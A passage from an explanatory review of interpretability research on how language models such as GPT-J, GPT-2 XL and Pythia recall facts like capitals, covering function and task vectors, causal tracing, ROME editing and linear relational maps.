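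They gave GPT-J prompts with ten worked examples of a task, such as countries and their capitals, and averaged each head's output at the last position over 100 prompts. To find out which heads mattered, they shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompts no longer showed a consistent task. They then inserted one head's average at a time and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. Of GPT-J's 448 heads, they kept the ten with the largest effect across 18 tasks. The *function vector* for a task is the sum of these heads' averages:

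$$v_{\text{capital}} = \sum_{h \in \text{top ten}} \bar{a}^{\,h}_{\text{capital}} .$$

They added this vector at layer 9 of 28, at the last position of a prompt without examples. Average accuracy on six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J, and from 8.2% to 83.8% in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. With the vector, GPT-J named 83.2% of capitals correctly. These figures cover only questions that the models could answer with ten examples, so they measure how well the vector replaces the examples.

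Function vectors also work in ordinary text. After "When you think of Netherlands," GPT-J continues with tulips and windmills, but with the capital vector it continues with Amsterdam. Across 20 new prompt formats with no examples, average accuracy was 40.0% with the vector and 6.2% without it.

The best evidence that later layers respond to the vector is that inserting it in a late layer has almost no effect. An offset that moved Poland directly to Warsaw would work just as well there as in earlier layers. Merullo's vector shows the opposite pattern, with strong effects in late layers and little or none in early ones. The two vectors have similar effects on capitals but apparently work in different ways.

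Antonyms support the same conclusion. No single offset can turn both "big" into "small" and "small" into "big". A constant change to the scores just before the output can't do both either, unless the opposite word's score minus the original word's, added up over the vectors for "big" and "small", is already positive. Yet Todd and colleagues' antonym vector gave the right answer 48.2% of the time.

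For capitals, simply making city names more likely explains more. Decoding the capital vector gives Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London and Madrid. Todd and colleagues built an artificial vector that matches the probabilities of the top 100 words in such a decoding. It scored only 4.8% on antonyms but 58.1% on capitals, with large variation between runs. Matching the whole vocabulary lowered the capitals score to 29.0%, so the promoted words can't be all that matters.

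### Task vectors and a dummy country

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, had the same idea independently but used the model's whole vector at one position instead of selected heads. Their prompts had the form "France → Paris". They ended each set of examples with a dummy query and saved the middle-layer vector at the final arrow, which they called the *task vector*. They then inserted it at the arrow in a prompt containing only the real query. The model had computed the vector without the real query, so the vector couldn't include an answer worked out for that query.

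On 18 tasks, this procedure kept about 80% to 90% of the accuracy that the models achieved with the examples in view. Without examples or a task vector, they reached only 10% to 20% of it. The results for capitals vary by model:

| Model | No examples | Task vector | Examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 19% | 72% | 80% |
| LLaMA 7B | 28% | 82% | 80% |
| LLaMA 13B | 17% | 84% | 86% |
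| Pythia 12B | 19% | 58% | 82% |

In LLaMA 13B, the highest-scoring words for the capital vector include "capital" and "cities", although neither appears in the examples. A task vector can also override the prompt. When Hendel and colleagues gave the model examples of choosing the last item in a list but inserted the vector for choosing the first, the model returned the first item 78% of the time.

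In these experiments, the model seems to represent the relation separately from the country. Todd and colleagues compare function vectors to the references that programs use to call functions. The comparison is apt, but a reference can also point to a function that searches a table. Lookup tables and selectors also need the relation as an input, and a function vector could provide it. The success of these vectors therefore shows that the relation has a reusable representation, but doesn't show how the model finds the answer.

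### Taking the last country in a list

If relations and arguments are separate, it should be possible to recombine them. Todd and colleagues tried this with lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". They extracted vectors for copying the first item, copying the last item and naming the capital of the first. They then calculated a vector for the capital of the last item:

$$v_{\text{last capital}} = v_{\text{last copy}} + v_{\text{first capital}} - v_{\text{first copy}} .$$

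Adding this vector to a prompt without examples made GPT-J answer correctly ("Paris" in this case) 60% of the time. Accuracy was 15% with a vector extracted directly from examples of the combined task, and 32% with ten examples in the prompt. Choosing a country and choosing what to do with it therefore seem at least partly independent, as in a program that calls get_capital on whichever country it selects.

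The sums work less well on tasks other than capitals, perhaps because promoting city names already helps so much with capitals. Accuracy was 6% for translating the last word into French, against 45% with ten examples, and 7% for giving its antonym, against 25%. For past tenses and plurals, the sums reached 29%, while GPT-J got about 90% right from examples.

### When one vector isn't enough

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, argue that a task vector works like a single worked example, blended from all the examples in the prompt. They derive this from simplified transformers with linear attention. With one example, an input x₁ and an answer y₁, such a model can estimate only the map

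$$W = y_1 x_1^{\top}, \qquad W x = (x_1 \cdot x)\, y_1 .$$

A matrix of this form has rank one, so it can turn x into y and y back into x only if x and y are equal or exact opposites. Task vectors should therefore fail on tasks that require mapping in both directions, such as changing lower-case letters to capitals and capitals to lower case.

They did fail in LLaMA 7B. The task vector was 91% accurate for changing letters to upper case and 99% for changing them to lower case. When the task mixed both directions, accuracy dropped to 55%, though the model still scored 100% with ten examples in the prompt. The model usually found the right letter but not the right case. Antonyms were an exception, with 73% accuracy. Dong and colleagues explain this by treating an antonym as roughly the negative of a word.

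However, this explanation can't be complete, because every output of a rank-one map is a multiple of the same vector. Such a map can't produce both Warsaw and Beijing, or even turn "a" into "A" and "b" into "B". Task vectors succeed at one-way tasks like these, so the rest of the model must be supplying the individual answers. The comparison with a single example also fits some tasks better than others. In LLaMA 13B, a task vector without examples scored 68.8% on factual tasks, and one ordinary example scored 69.5%. On tasks such as verb forms and plurals, the vector scored 85.2%, compared with 56.2% for one example.

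*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that the vectors that form naturally are often weak and mixed with information about the query. An additional training objective can make them stronger and less mixed with that information, but a model trained that way is poor evidence about how ordinary models recall facts. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) tries to remove irrelevant content from function vectors in GPT-J by using only the part of an attention head's output that differs from its expected value on general text.

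### How the vectors form

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared the heads that carry function vectors with *induction heads*, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. They tested 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, including GPT-2 Medium. Disabling function-vector heads greatly reduced accuracy on tasks with worked examples. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as disabling random heads, provided the main function-vector heads stayed intact.

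Many heads behaved like induction heads early in training and later became function-vector heads, while no head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that simple copying helps a model learn the more abstract function-vector mechanism. This would explain how a model learns to recognise a task from examples. But the prompt "The capital of Poland is" states the relation in words, so a model may not need these heads to identify it.

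*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) finds that some heads keep the vector within the range of possible answers for the task, while others turn it towards the right answer. A constant vector for capitals could replace the first group, but turning the vector towards Warsaw requires information about Poland.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) finds that, in small transformers trained on artificial sequences, task vectors are diffuse early in training but later form well-separated clusters. By the end of training, they contain nearly all the information needed to identify which training task produced a sequence. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) similarly finds that, in 12 pretrained models with up to 8 billion parameters, the model's internal vector moves towards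 a familiar task's vector as examples of that task accumulate. When the researchers change the questions or answers in an unnatural way, the internal vector stays almost at right angles to the space that the familiar task vectors span. Task vectors in these models thus seem to select relations learned in training, which could let a model refer to get_capital without working it out again from each set of examples.

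## Tracing where the fact is retrieved

GPT-2 Medium may have already retrieved the capital while processing the country's name, which would explain how the fixed vector that Merullo and colleagues inserted could turn "China" into "Beijing". Researchers have looked for early retrieval by corrupting the model's representation of the subject's name, then restoring some of the original activations to see which ones bring back the correct answer.

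### Repairing one vector at a time

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, called their method *causal tracing*. It is activation patching with noise in place of a second prompt. They ran GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, three times on sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the first run they saved every internal vector. In the second they added random noise to the starting vectors of "Space" and "Needle", about three times as large as the normal variation among such vectors, so that the model lost track of which building the sentence was about. The third run had the same noise, but they restored one vector h, at one token and one layer, to its saved value. The resulting gain in the probability of the right answer o is the vector's *indirect effect*:

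$$\text{IE}(h) = P(o \mid \text{noise},\ h \text{ restored}) - P(o \mid \text{noise}) .$$

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring only the vector at the subject's last token in layer 15 (of 48) recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss. Restoring vectors at the last position of the prompt also had large effects in the top layers, as expected, because the answer has to be there by the end. The effect at the subject's last token was the new finding. The model's computation at "Needle" can't depend on which fact about the Space Needle is needed, because the words "is in downtown" come later.

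Most of the early effect came from MLPs. Restoring MLP outputs at the subject's last token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs there recovered 1.6. Meng and colleagues also restored a vector from one of the lowest layers while keeping the later MLPs at that token fixed at their noisy outputs. The restored vector then had no effect. Restoring vectors from higher layers had an effect whether or not the later MLPs were fixed. The middle MLPs therefore add something at "Needle" that the answer depends on.

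Meng and colleagues concluded that these MLPs take in a representation of the subject and output memorised facts about it, which attention later copies to the last position. But the MLPs might only combine "Space" and "Needle" into a representation of one particular tower, and later layers might then retrieve its city. Causal tracing alone can't distinguish these possibilities, because noise removes the subject's identity and anything that restores the identity will also restore the answer.

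### Writing a new value under a key

To test their conclusion, Meng and colleagues tried to change single facts by editing one MLP. They treated its second matrix, W, as a memory in which each key is a whole pattern of neuron activity, not a single neuron. For the Space Needle, the key k* is the average pattern at the name's last token when the name follows 50 short random texts. The value v* is a vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when the MLP puts it out at that token. They found v* by gradual adjustment, with a penalty for changing what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a". They then replaced W with

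$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,(C^{-1} k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1} k_*)^{\top} k_*} ,$$

where C describes how neuron activity usually varies, estimated from Wikipedia text. Multiplying the new matrix by k* gives exactly v*. For any other key k, the output changes by

$$(v_* - W k_*)\;\frac{k_*^{\top} C^{-1} k}{k_*^{\top} C^{-1} k_*} ,$$

so a subject whose pattern hardly overlaps with the Space Needle's is hardly affected. The added matrix has rank one, which gives the method its name, Rank-One Model Editing or ROME.

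Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false facts in GPT-2 XL. The new answer became more probable than the old one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects whose facts should not have changed, the right answer was more probable than the new one in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Editing the knowledge neurons selected by Dai and colleagues' method made the new answer more probable than the old one in only 28.7% of cases, compared with 22.2% in the unedited model. ROME worked best at the subject's last token in the middle layers, consistent with the causal tracing results.

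The key contains nothing about the relation, because each text used to compute it ends with the subject's name. A pairwise entry for Space Needle and location would need a key that includes both. Yet later, unedited layers read the new city from the subject's vector. Enrich-then-select predicts this result, which is evidence against pairwise storage being the only way GPT-2 XL can recall a fact.

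A successful ROME edit doesn't show that the model stores its original facts in the same way. The search for v* accepted any vector that produces "Paris", so it may have found one that makes the model favor "Paris" whatever the question is. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) cites work by Thibodeau suggesting that ROME may just introduce a "loud" fact. Testing similar subjects wouldn't reveal this, because those prompts keep the relation and change the subject. When Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. That could be a sensible consequence of the new fact, or a sign that the model now brings medicine into anything it writes about Curie.

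### Edits succeed in other layers too

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that edits to individual facts don't work best at the layers where causal tracing locates those facts. Edits should work best there if tracing finds where the model stores a fact. Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J, and for many of them the tracing effect peaked outside layers 4 to 9, where the standard methods make their edits. They then edited the facts at nine layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the editing method ROME worked. Adding the tracing effect for each fact at each layer raised the figure to 94.8%.

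These numbers are weaker evidence against tracing than they seem, because ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer except the last, which left very little variation to explain. However, Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods, and tried erasing and strengthening facts, and the tracing results never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation. Causal tracing of MLPs also locates facts only roughly, because it usually restores five or ten neighbouring layers together.

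Hase and colleagues still credit tracing with revealing the role of MLPs at the subject's last token. In their view, tracing measures where a model carries information about a fact, while editing measures where an intervention can override that information. Their result undermines the use of a successful edit as proof that the edited layer held the fact.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, offered an explanation for the mismatch. Their argument concerns patching a single direction inside an MLP's neuron activity, with the rest left alone. GPT-2's MLPs have four times as many neurons as outputs, so the second matrix ignores most directions. Suppose the activity has two coordinates. The first differs between landmarks, but the second matrix ignores it. The second coordinate would push the answer towards Rome if it were negative, but it is zero for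 every landmark. The Eiffel Tower gives a = (1, 0) and the Colosseum gives b = (−1, 0). In normal operation this MLP therefore contributes nothing to the choice between Paris and Rome. Patching the Colosseum's value along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2 gives

$$a + \big((b-a)\cdot v\big)\,v = (1,0) - (1,1) = (0,-1) .$$

The second coordinate is now negative, and the model answers "Rome". The patch has used the difference in a direction the model ignores to activate another direction that the model doesn't normally use. A researcher who saw only the changed answer would conclude that the MLP stores where landmarks are.

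Makelov and colleagues found directions like this in GPT-2 XL with the search method behind distributed alignment search. Patching them often changed the model's answer from one landmark's location to another's. The effect disappeared when they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's second matrix ignores, and replacing the MLP's entire activity had almost no effect. They also proved that a ROME edit closely resembles a one-direction intervention of this type, and measured a close match in layers 20 to 35. A rank-one edit can therefore succeed in a layer that plays no part in recalling the fact, as Hase and colleagues observed.

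This argument applies to searches for a "country variable" within an MLP, but not to causal tracing, which restores complete vectors and complete MLP outputs. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream instead. In a task about which of two people receives an object, a direction they found in GPT-2 Small's residual stream reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 141%. The reduction was still 128% after they removed the part of the direction that the relevant attention heads ignore. For a direction inside an MLP, the same check cut the effect from 47% to 14%.

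*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) responds to their paper. Makelov and colleagues also consider the possibility that the MLP really does carry the information in two directions whose effects cancel, and that the patch changes only one of them. They think this is unlikely, partly because they found such directions even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

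### How an attribute reaches the last position

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced how information moves from the subject to the answer. For each of two models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, they used about 1,200 facts that the model completed correctly. The GPT-2 XL facts are the 1,209 that Saynova and colleagues later re-examined, so averages over them probably include many answers that the model could have guessed.

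The first step is *enrichment*. At each layer, Geva and colleagues decoded the vector at the subject's last token and measured what share of the 50 top-ranked words appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. The share rose through the network to nearly 50%, compared with 4.1% for the average of the name's starting vectors in GPT-2 XL. After 40 layers, "Iron Man" decodes to words such as "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". Setting the MLP outputs to zero in ten consecutive early layers reduced the share at layer 40 by about 88%, while doing the same to attention reduced it by less than 30%.

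This supplies some of what causal tracing lacked, because the MLPs evidently do more than identify the subject. But a word can appear in a Wikipedia paragraph about a subject without expressing a fact about it. The decoded words for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, include "Jakarta" and "Indonesia", but also "Bangkok" and "Thailand". Enrichment seems to bring up both facts and loose associations.

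In the second step, information about the relation moves to the last position, and in the third, information about the subject does too. Geva and colleagues found this order by stopping the last position from attending to particular words in a range of neighbouring layers (nine in GPT-2 XL, five in GPT-J). Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words reduced it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. The order was the same whether the subject or the relation came first in the sentence, so it isn't just a result of reading from left to right. In "The capital of Poland is", the vector at "Poland" could depend on "capital", but the last position still seems to receive the relation first.

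The last position often receives the answer itself from the subject. In 68.2% of prompts, at least one layer's attention output at that position had the model's eventual answer as its top word, which Geva and colleagues call *extraction*. The extraction rate fell to 30.2% when they blocked attention to the subject and to 31.5% when they blocked attention to everything else. Extraction also depended on enrichment. The rate fell by up to half when they gave the attention layers the subject's vectors from earlier layers, before the MLPs had finished adding to them.

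In extraction cases, the answer's average rank in the subject's vector at this point was about 1,000 out of a vocabulary of roughly 50,000, so the attention heads aren't just copying the most prominent word. They might be selecting an attribute that the unembedding doesn't show well, or contributing part of the fact themselves.

The heads' weights suggest that the heads help retrieve the fact. In 30.2% of the extraction cases in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, at least one head's matrices put the answer among the top ten words when applied to just the starting vector of a token in the subject's name. Some heads do this for hundreds of subjects. Such a head could be a small shared operation or a small table, as with the head in GPT-2 Small that turns some countries into their capitals. So the enrichment may have retrieved only part of the fact before selection.

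### Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan

Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to find out how MLPs perform the early lookup. They chose athletes because a name made of two tokens has to be looked up as a whole. In Pythia 2.8B, early attention heads add a representation of the first name to that of the surname, at the surname's position. MLPs 2 to 6 turn this sum into a representation of the athlete's sport (baseball, basketball or American football), which later heads read.

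No linear function f can do this properly, because it would have to satisfy

$$f(\text{Michael Jordan}) + f(\text{Tim Duncan}) = f(\text{Michael Duncan}) + f(\text{Tim Jordan}) .$$

If f gives the first two a high score for basketball, it must also give a high score to at least one of the others, whether or not they play basketball. The lookup needs a logical AND, which responds to "Michael" and "Jordan" together but not to either alone. A single neuron can compute this, as the one for Poland and "capital" did in the toy layer. Some country names, such as South Korea, also need an AND, because "South" also occurs in South Sudan and "Korea" in North Korea.

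The team's first hypothesis was *single-step detokenization*. Many neurons would each recognise a full name independently and add all the known facts about that person, with no intermediate steps. Three experiments contradicted it:

- Cutting the connections between the five MLPs made the model worse at identifying the sport, especially when MLP 2 was the one cut off. The MLPs are therefore not working independently.
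- For nine facts about Michael Jordan, the neurons that mattered for one fact were mostly not the ones that mattered for another. Only his draft year and an Olympic year showed a moderate correlation.
- Neurons that directly affected the sport did only part of the AND themselves.

For the last experiment, the team compared a neuron's activity E on four kinds of name:

$$E(\text{Michael Jordan}) - E(\text{Michael, other}) - E(\text{other, Jordan}) + E(\text{other, other}) .$$

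This measure is 1 for a neuron that computes a perfect AND and 0 for one that adds the two names' contributions. At the median, only about 23% of the total arose in the neuron's own nonlinearity, and earlier MLPs supplied the rest.

The other hypothesis, *hash and lookup*, allows for such intermediate steps. The first few MLPs would scramble the sum to give every full name its own vector, nearly at right angles to the others. Michael Duncan's vector would then no longer resemble Michael Jordan's, so later MLPs could look up each name without confusing the two. The MLPs did break up the linear structure, about 60% to 70% of the way. But pure scrambling should treat known and unknown names alike, whereas the MLPs produced larger outputs for known ones. It should also keep the sport unreadable until the lookup begins, but a simple classifier could read the sport increasingly well from layer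 to layer, with a jump between layers 4 and 5. A weaker version, in which scrambling and lookup overlap, fits these results, but the team found it very hard to test.

One neuron in layer 5 did have a recognisable role. It was more active for baseball players than for other athletes, and removing it raised the model's prediction loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. In part, it amplified the signal for a sport that earlier layers had identified. It also responded to unrelated text, such as the word "External" in Wikipedia's "External Links".

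The Google DeepMind team showed where the lookup happens and what it outputs, but considered the attempt mostly a failure because they had not found intermediate steps that a person could follow. For arbitrary facts, there may be no such steps. If nothing about an athlete's name predicts the sport, the only possible solution is a table, which a network can spread over thousands of weights in any way that works. The many neurons behind one athlete's sport would then store the association together, even though no single neuron looks like a table entry. This evidence covers only athletes, three sports and one model, but the pairing of countries with capitals is equally arbitrary.

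### Partial answers that add up

The steps Geva and colleagues describe suggest that the relation acts as a query that picks one attribute. Chughtai and colleagues, who also worked mainly with Pythia 2.8B, found a less exact process in which several partial answers add up. They measured each attention head's direct contribution to the score of the right answer, then split that contribution by the words the head attended to.

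*Subject heads* get more than ten times as much of their contribution from the subject as from the relation. They extract particular types of attribute regardless of the relation in the prompt. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one subject head still promotes "basketball". *Relation heads* get their contribution mainly from the relation. Given a prompt about capitals, they promote many cities, almost regardless of the country. *Mixed heads* attend to both the subject and the relation, and promote the right answer more than the alternatives.

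Take "Germany has capital city". The subject supports "Berlin" but also "Rhine", and the relation supports "Berlin" but also "London". With invented scores for just these three words, the sum looks like this:

| Contribution | Berlin | Rhine | London |
|---|---|---|---|
| From Germany | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| From "capital city" | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Sum | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Probability from the sum | 79% | 11% | 11% |

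Germany's contribution alone would give Berlin and Rhine 47% each. Only the sum of the two contributions identifies Berlin. This is close to the cruder method a model could use to arrive at Canberra. Chughtai and colleagues also found that wrong answers of both kinds, other facts about the subject and other members of the category, ranked high among the model's predictions, as adding the contributions should produce.

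The real heads are more selective than those in the table. Some subject heads extract only countries or only sports, and they can extract an attribute only if the subject's vector already contains it. The study is also small, with hand-written prompts, and a fact counted as known if the answer was among the model's top ten words. Preliminary results suggested that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models. Still, if recall works by addition, the model may have no single step that corresponds to get_capital.

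### Re-tests on newer models

In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated causal tracing on 17 models, with 100 facts each. In the GPT and Llama families, restoring early MLP outputs at the subject's last token had the largest effect, with a few exceptions. In Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models and the DeepSeek models built on them, restoring early attention outputs also had a large effect, often larger than that of restoring MLP outputs. Choe and colleagues concluded that Qwen models store many of their facts in attention.

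Their second test suggests the opposite. They restored the subject's vector but kept one module at its noisy value, choosing the layer where that module's effects were most concentrated. The table shows how much of the recovery this removed.

| Model | Attention kept noisy | MLP kept noisy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen, 1.5B | 0% | 84% |

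By this measure, MLPs matter most in all four models. Choe and colleagues argue that information can get around a blocked attention layer, and they trust a third test more. In that test, they set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero. Doing this to early attention layers in Qwen models greatly reduced the number of subject-related words in the model's top 50. But early attention also has to combine the tokens of a name, as it does for athletes in Pythia. If it can't, the MLPs have no complete name to look up, and the related words will disappear regardless of where the model stores the facts.

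Later results suggest that attention plays a smaller role in Qwen. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports the same two sites in four models, including one from the Qwen family. The early site is mainly due to MLPs in every model, and early attention contributes secondarily in Qwen and in Dream, which started from Qwen's weights.

Some of these models are masked diffusion models, which fill in hidden words and, unlike GPT-2, can use the text on both sides. The vector at "Poland" can therefore depend on words that come later, so it doesn't have to hold information for every possible question about Poland. Retrieval still happens early, which suggests that this requirement is not the whole reason for early retrieval in ordinary models. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that in LLaDA-8B, restoring the early MLPs recovered 0.917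 of the effect, while restoring the late ones recovered 0.207. The most important position shifts from the subject to the hidden word only in the last few layers.

A model may be unable to use a lookup in its early layers if it identifies the subject later. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) studied models that accept images as well as text. Three LLaVA models were built on language models that recall facts through early MLPs at the subject's name, but they could not use those MLPs when a picture showed the subject. These models have the lookup, but its argument, the subject, has to be in the right form by the time the early layers run. By contrast, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B used a similar pathway for names and pictures.

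### An early lookup and a late MLP step

Merullo and colleagues located get_capital in MLPs at the last position, two-thirds of the way through the network or later. The work on early retrieval doesn't rule out a role for those MLPs. In GPT-2 XL, Geva and colleagues found that the answer ranked first in at least one MLP output at the last position for 31.3% of prompts, including some where no attention layer had extracted it. *Too Late to Recall* lists both MLPs and attention at the late site in the language models it tested.

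The late MLPs may promote the relation's category as a whole. Chughtai and colleagues found that the MLPs at the last position promoted many members of the category, such as many different sports, without favouring the right one. The MLPs' effect was nearly the same whatever the subject. Merullo's vector and the intercept that Lv and colleagues found are also the same for every country, so they may work this way too.

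A model could then recall Poland's capital as follows. Early MLPs add information about Warsaw to the vector at "Poland", along with much else. Attention heads bring the country's name and a weaker signal for "Warsaw" to the last position. A late MLP then promotes capitals in general, or suppresses names of countries, so "Warsaw" overtakes "Poland". Through the logit lens, the late MLP looks like a function that turns "Poland" into "Warsaw", although the association between them came from an earlier layer.

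This combination is an inference from different models and prompts, and may not hold for every relation. GPT-2 Medium never shows the country first when it recalls a language, so the late step may matter less for languages. To test the combination directly for capitals, a researcher could disable the early MLPs at "China", add the country's name back at the last position, and insert Merullo's vector. If the early MLPs supply the association, "Beijing" should lose its advantage over other capitals. If "Beijing" still ranked first, the heads or the geometry of the word vectors would have to match the country to its capital, and the case for a shared operation would be much stronger.

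## One linear map per relation

If GPT-J's early layers add information about Warsaw to the vector at "Poland", the remaining layers still have to find it and turn it into a prediction. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, showed that for many relations a single matrix and a single offset can stand in for all of those layers:

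$$o \approx W s + b .$$

Here s is the vector at the subject's last token in a middle layer, and o is the final vector at the last position, just before the unembedding. Each relation, such as a country's capital or its language, has its own W and b. Together, W and b form a *linear relational embedding* (LRE), a term from earlier work by Paccanaro and Hinton. Word-vector arithmetic is the special case in which W leaves s unchanged and b is the offset d. A general matrix is more flexible than an offset alone because it can discard the differences between Argentina and Mexico and give Spanish for both.

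### Derivatives at eight countries

The obvious way to find W is to collect the vectors of some countries and their capitals and fit a matrix to them. With eight countries and vectors of 4,096 numbers, this works badly, because countless matrices fit eight examples perfectly. Hernandez and colleagues used the model's derivatives instead. For one country, they calculated how much each number in the final vector changes when each number in the country's vector changes slightly. The result is the *Jacobian*, a matrix J with nearly 17 million entries. It gives a linear approximation of the model's step F from subject to answer, accurate close to that country:

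$$F(s) \approx F(s_i) + J_i\,(s - s_i) .$$

They did this for eight countries, each time with the other seven as worked examples in the prompt, and averaged the results:

$$W = \frac{1}{8}\sum_i J_i , \qquad b = \frac{1}{8}\sum_i \big(F(s_i) - J_i s_i\big) .$$

The averaged matrix underestimates how much the answer depends on the subject. GPT-J's final vector changes about 4.2 times as much from one country to another as W predicts. Hernandez and colleagues attribute this to the model's rescaling of its vectors. They correct for it by multiplying W by a constant (2.25 for GPT-J), which would be unnecessary if the step were exactly linear. The correction raised the map's average agreement with the model from 43% to 59%.

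### From superlatives to company CEOs

The researchers tested 47 relations: 26 factual, 8 commonsense (such as the colour of a fruit), 6 linguistic and 7 about stereotypes. They used only subjects for which the model answers correctly, and measured *faithfulness*, or how often the map and the model have the same top word. In GPT-J, faithfulness exceeded 60% for almost half of the relations. It was about 93% for superlatives, 78% for athletes' sports and 41% to 46% for occupations, depending on the wording of the prompt.

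For capitals, faithfulness was between 84% and 87%. The dataset has only 24 countries, though, and eight were used to build the map, so the figure means 13 or 14 of the remaining 16. For company CEOs, no linear method reached more than 6%, although GPT-J named dozens of CEOs correctly. The relations that fit worst tend to be those whose answers are names of people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that a model can't reliably encode so many possible answers linearly at one layer.

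Simpler maps were less faithful, whether they decoded the subject's vector directly or added an offset without a matrix. The offset's weaker result doesn't contradict Merullo's 2023 results, because Merullo's vector acts at the last position in late layers, after attention has brought information there. The linear map also failed on the subject's starting vector, as expected if it relies on the early layers to enrich that vector.

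For the sports relation, the map worked on vectors from layers 7 to 17 but abruptly failed on those from later layers. This did not happen when the prompt left out "plays the sport of", so that the sport directly followed the athlete's name. The researchers suspect that later layers overwrite information about the subject with information about the next word.

### Running the map backwards

A map can agree with a model without capturing anything the model uses. To check this, Hernandez and colleagues used the map in reverse. Suppose the aim is to make GPT-J answer "Beijing" when the prompt asks about Poland. The required change to Poland's vector is the one that the map would turn into the difference between the two answers:

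$$\Delta s = W^{\dagger}\,(o_{\text{Beijing}} - o_{\text{Warsaw}}) .$$

W† is an approximate inverse of W that keeps only the directions to which W responds most strongly. A full inverse would divide by numbers close to zero, amplifying noise until it hid the useful part. The researchers added Δs to the vector at the subject and ran the rest of the model as usual.

The new answer became the model's top prediction in about 94% of cases for capitals and 81% on average across the relations. The edit worked nearly as well as replacing the whole vector with the other subject's. Inserting a vector for the answer itself did not have the same effect, so the edit does more than write "Beijing" into the prompt. *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that directions from inverted maps also work well as classifiers, for example for recognising places in China.

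The edit shows that GPT-J's later layers respond to the directions that the map picks out. But an edit counted as successful if it changed the answer for the relation in question, even if it would also have changed Poland's language to Chinese. Such an edit would amount to a partial swap of one country for another, which all three accounts of recall predict.

### What eight examples can prove

A map built from eight countries that works on others looks a lot like get_capital. Whether it rules out stored country-capital pairs depends on how a model stores them. In the toy MLP with one neuron for each country and relation, China's neuron is inactive when the input is Poland, so the derivative at Poland contains nothing about Beijing. A map averaged over eight countries would therefore fail on a ninth. The results for capitals are good evidence that GPT-J's later layers don't store capitals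 this way.

A lookup table can also be linear, however. Suppose every country's vector has length one and is at right angles to all the others, and the later layers multiply it by

$$W = \sum_i o_i\, s_i^{\top} .$$

Each term stores one arbitrary pair, such as Poland and Warsaw. Multiplying the matrix by Poland's vector removes every other term and leaves Warsaw. A linear map has the same derivative everywhere, so the Jacobian at Poland is the entire table, including the entry for China. The map would therefore work perfectly on new countries, even though the facts have nothing in common. A matrix of GPT-J's size has room for 4,096 such entries.

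Maps fitted to data avoid this problem because a regression has no access to the later layers. Capitals are arbitrary, so if a regression fitted only on other countries gives Canberra for Australia, the information must be in Australia's vector, in a format that the countries share. Ravfogel and colleagues report this for trained readouts tested on new subjects.

### Maps for properties

If the map for capitals captures one particular function, it shouldn't work for other relations. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* by applying each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. They scored the maps against the correct answers instead of the model's own. The scores form a square grid, with each map's score on its own relation along the diagonal.

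For Hernandez's 47 relations, most of the high scores come from maps tested on their own relation, but some maps score above 70% on a different one. Christ and colleagues then built a set of 79 relations with deliberate overlaps. The maps for a city's country, a landmark's country and a food's country of origin were largely interchangeable, as were several maps for antonyms. GPT-J, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-NeoX-20B all had such groups of interchangeable maps. Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps extract broad properties, such as "the country of something", instead of encoding specific relations.

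Some blocks are more convincing than others. Three maps for gender stereotypes scored around 65% on one another's subjects, but these relations have only two possible answers, so always guessing the same one would do nearly as well. Other overlaps come from spelling. The map for a word's first letter works on superlatives, probably because "biggest" and "big" can begin with the same token. The country block is better evidence because the map's output has to identify the right country from the whole vocabulary.

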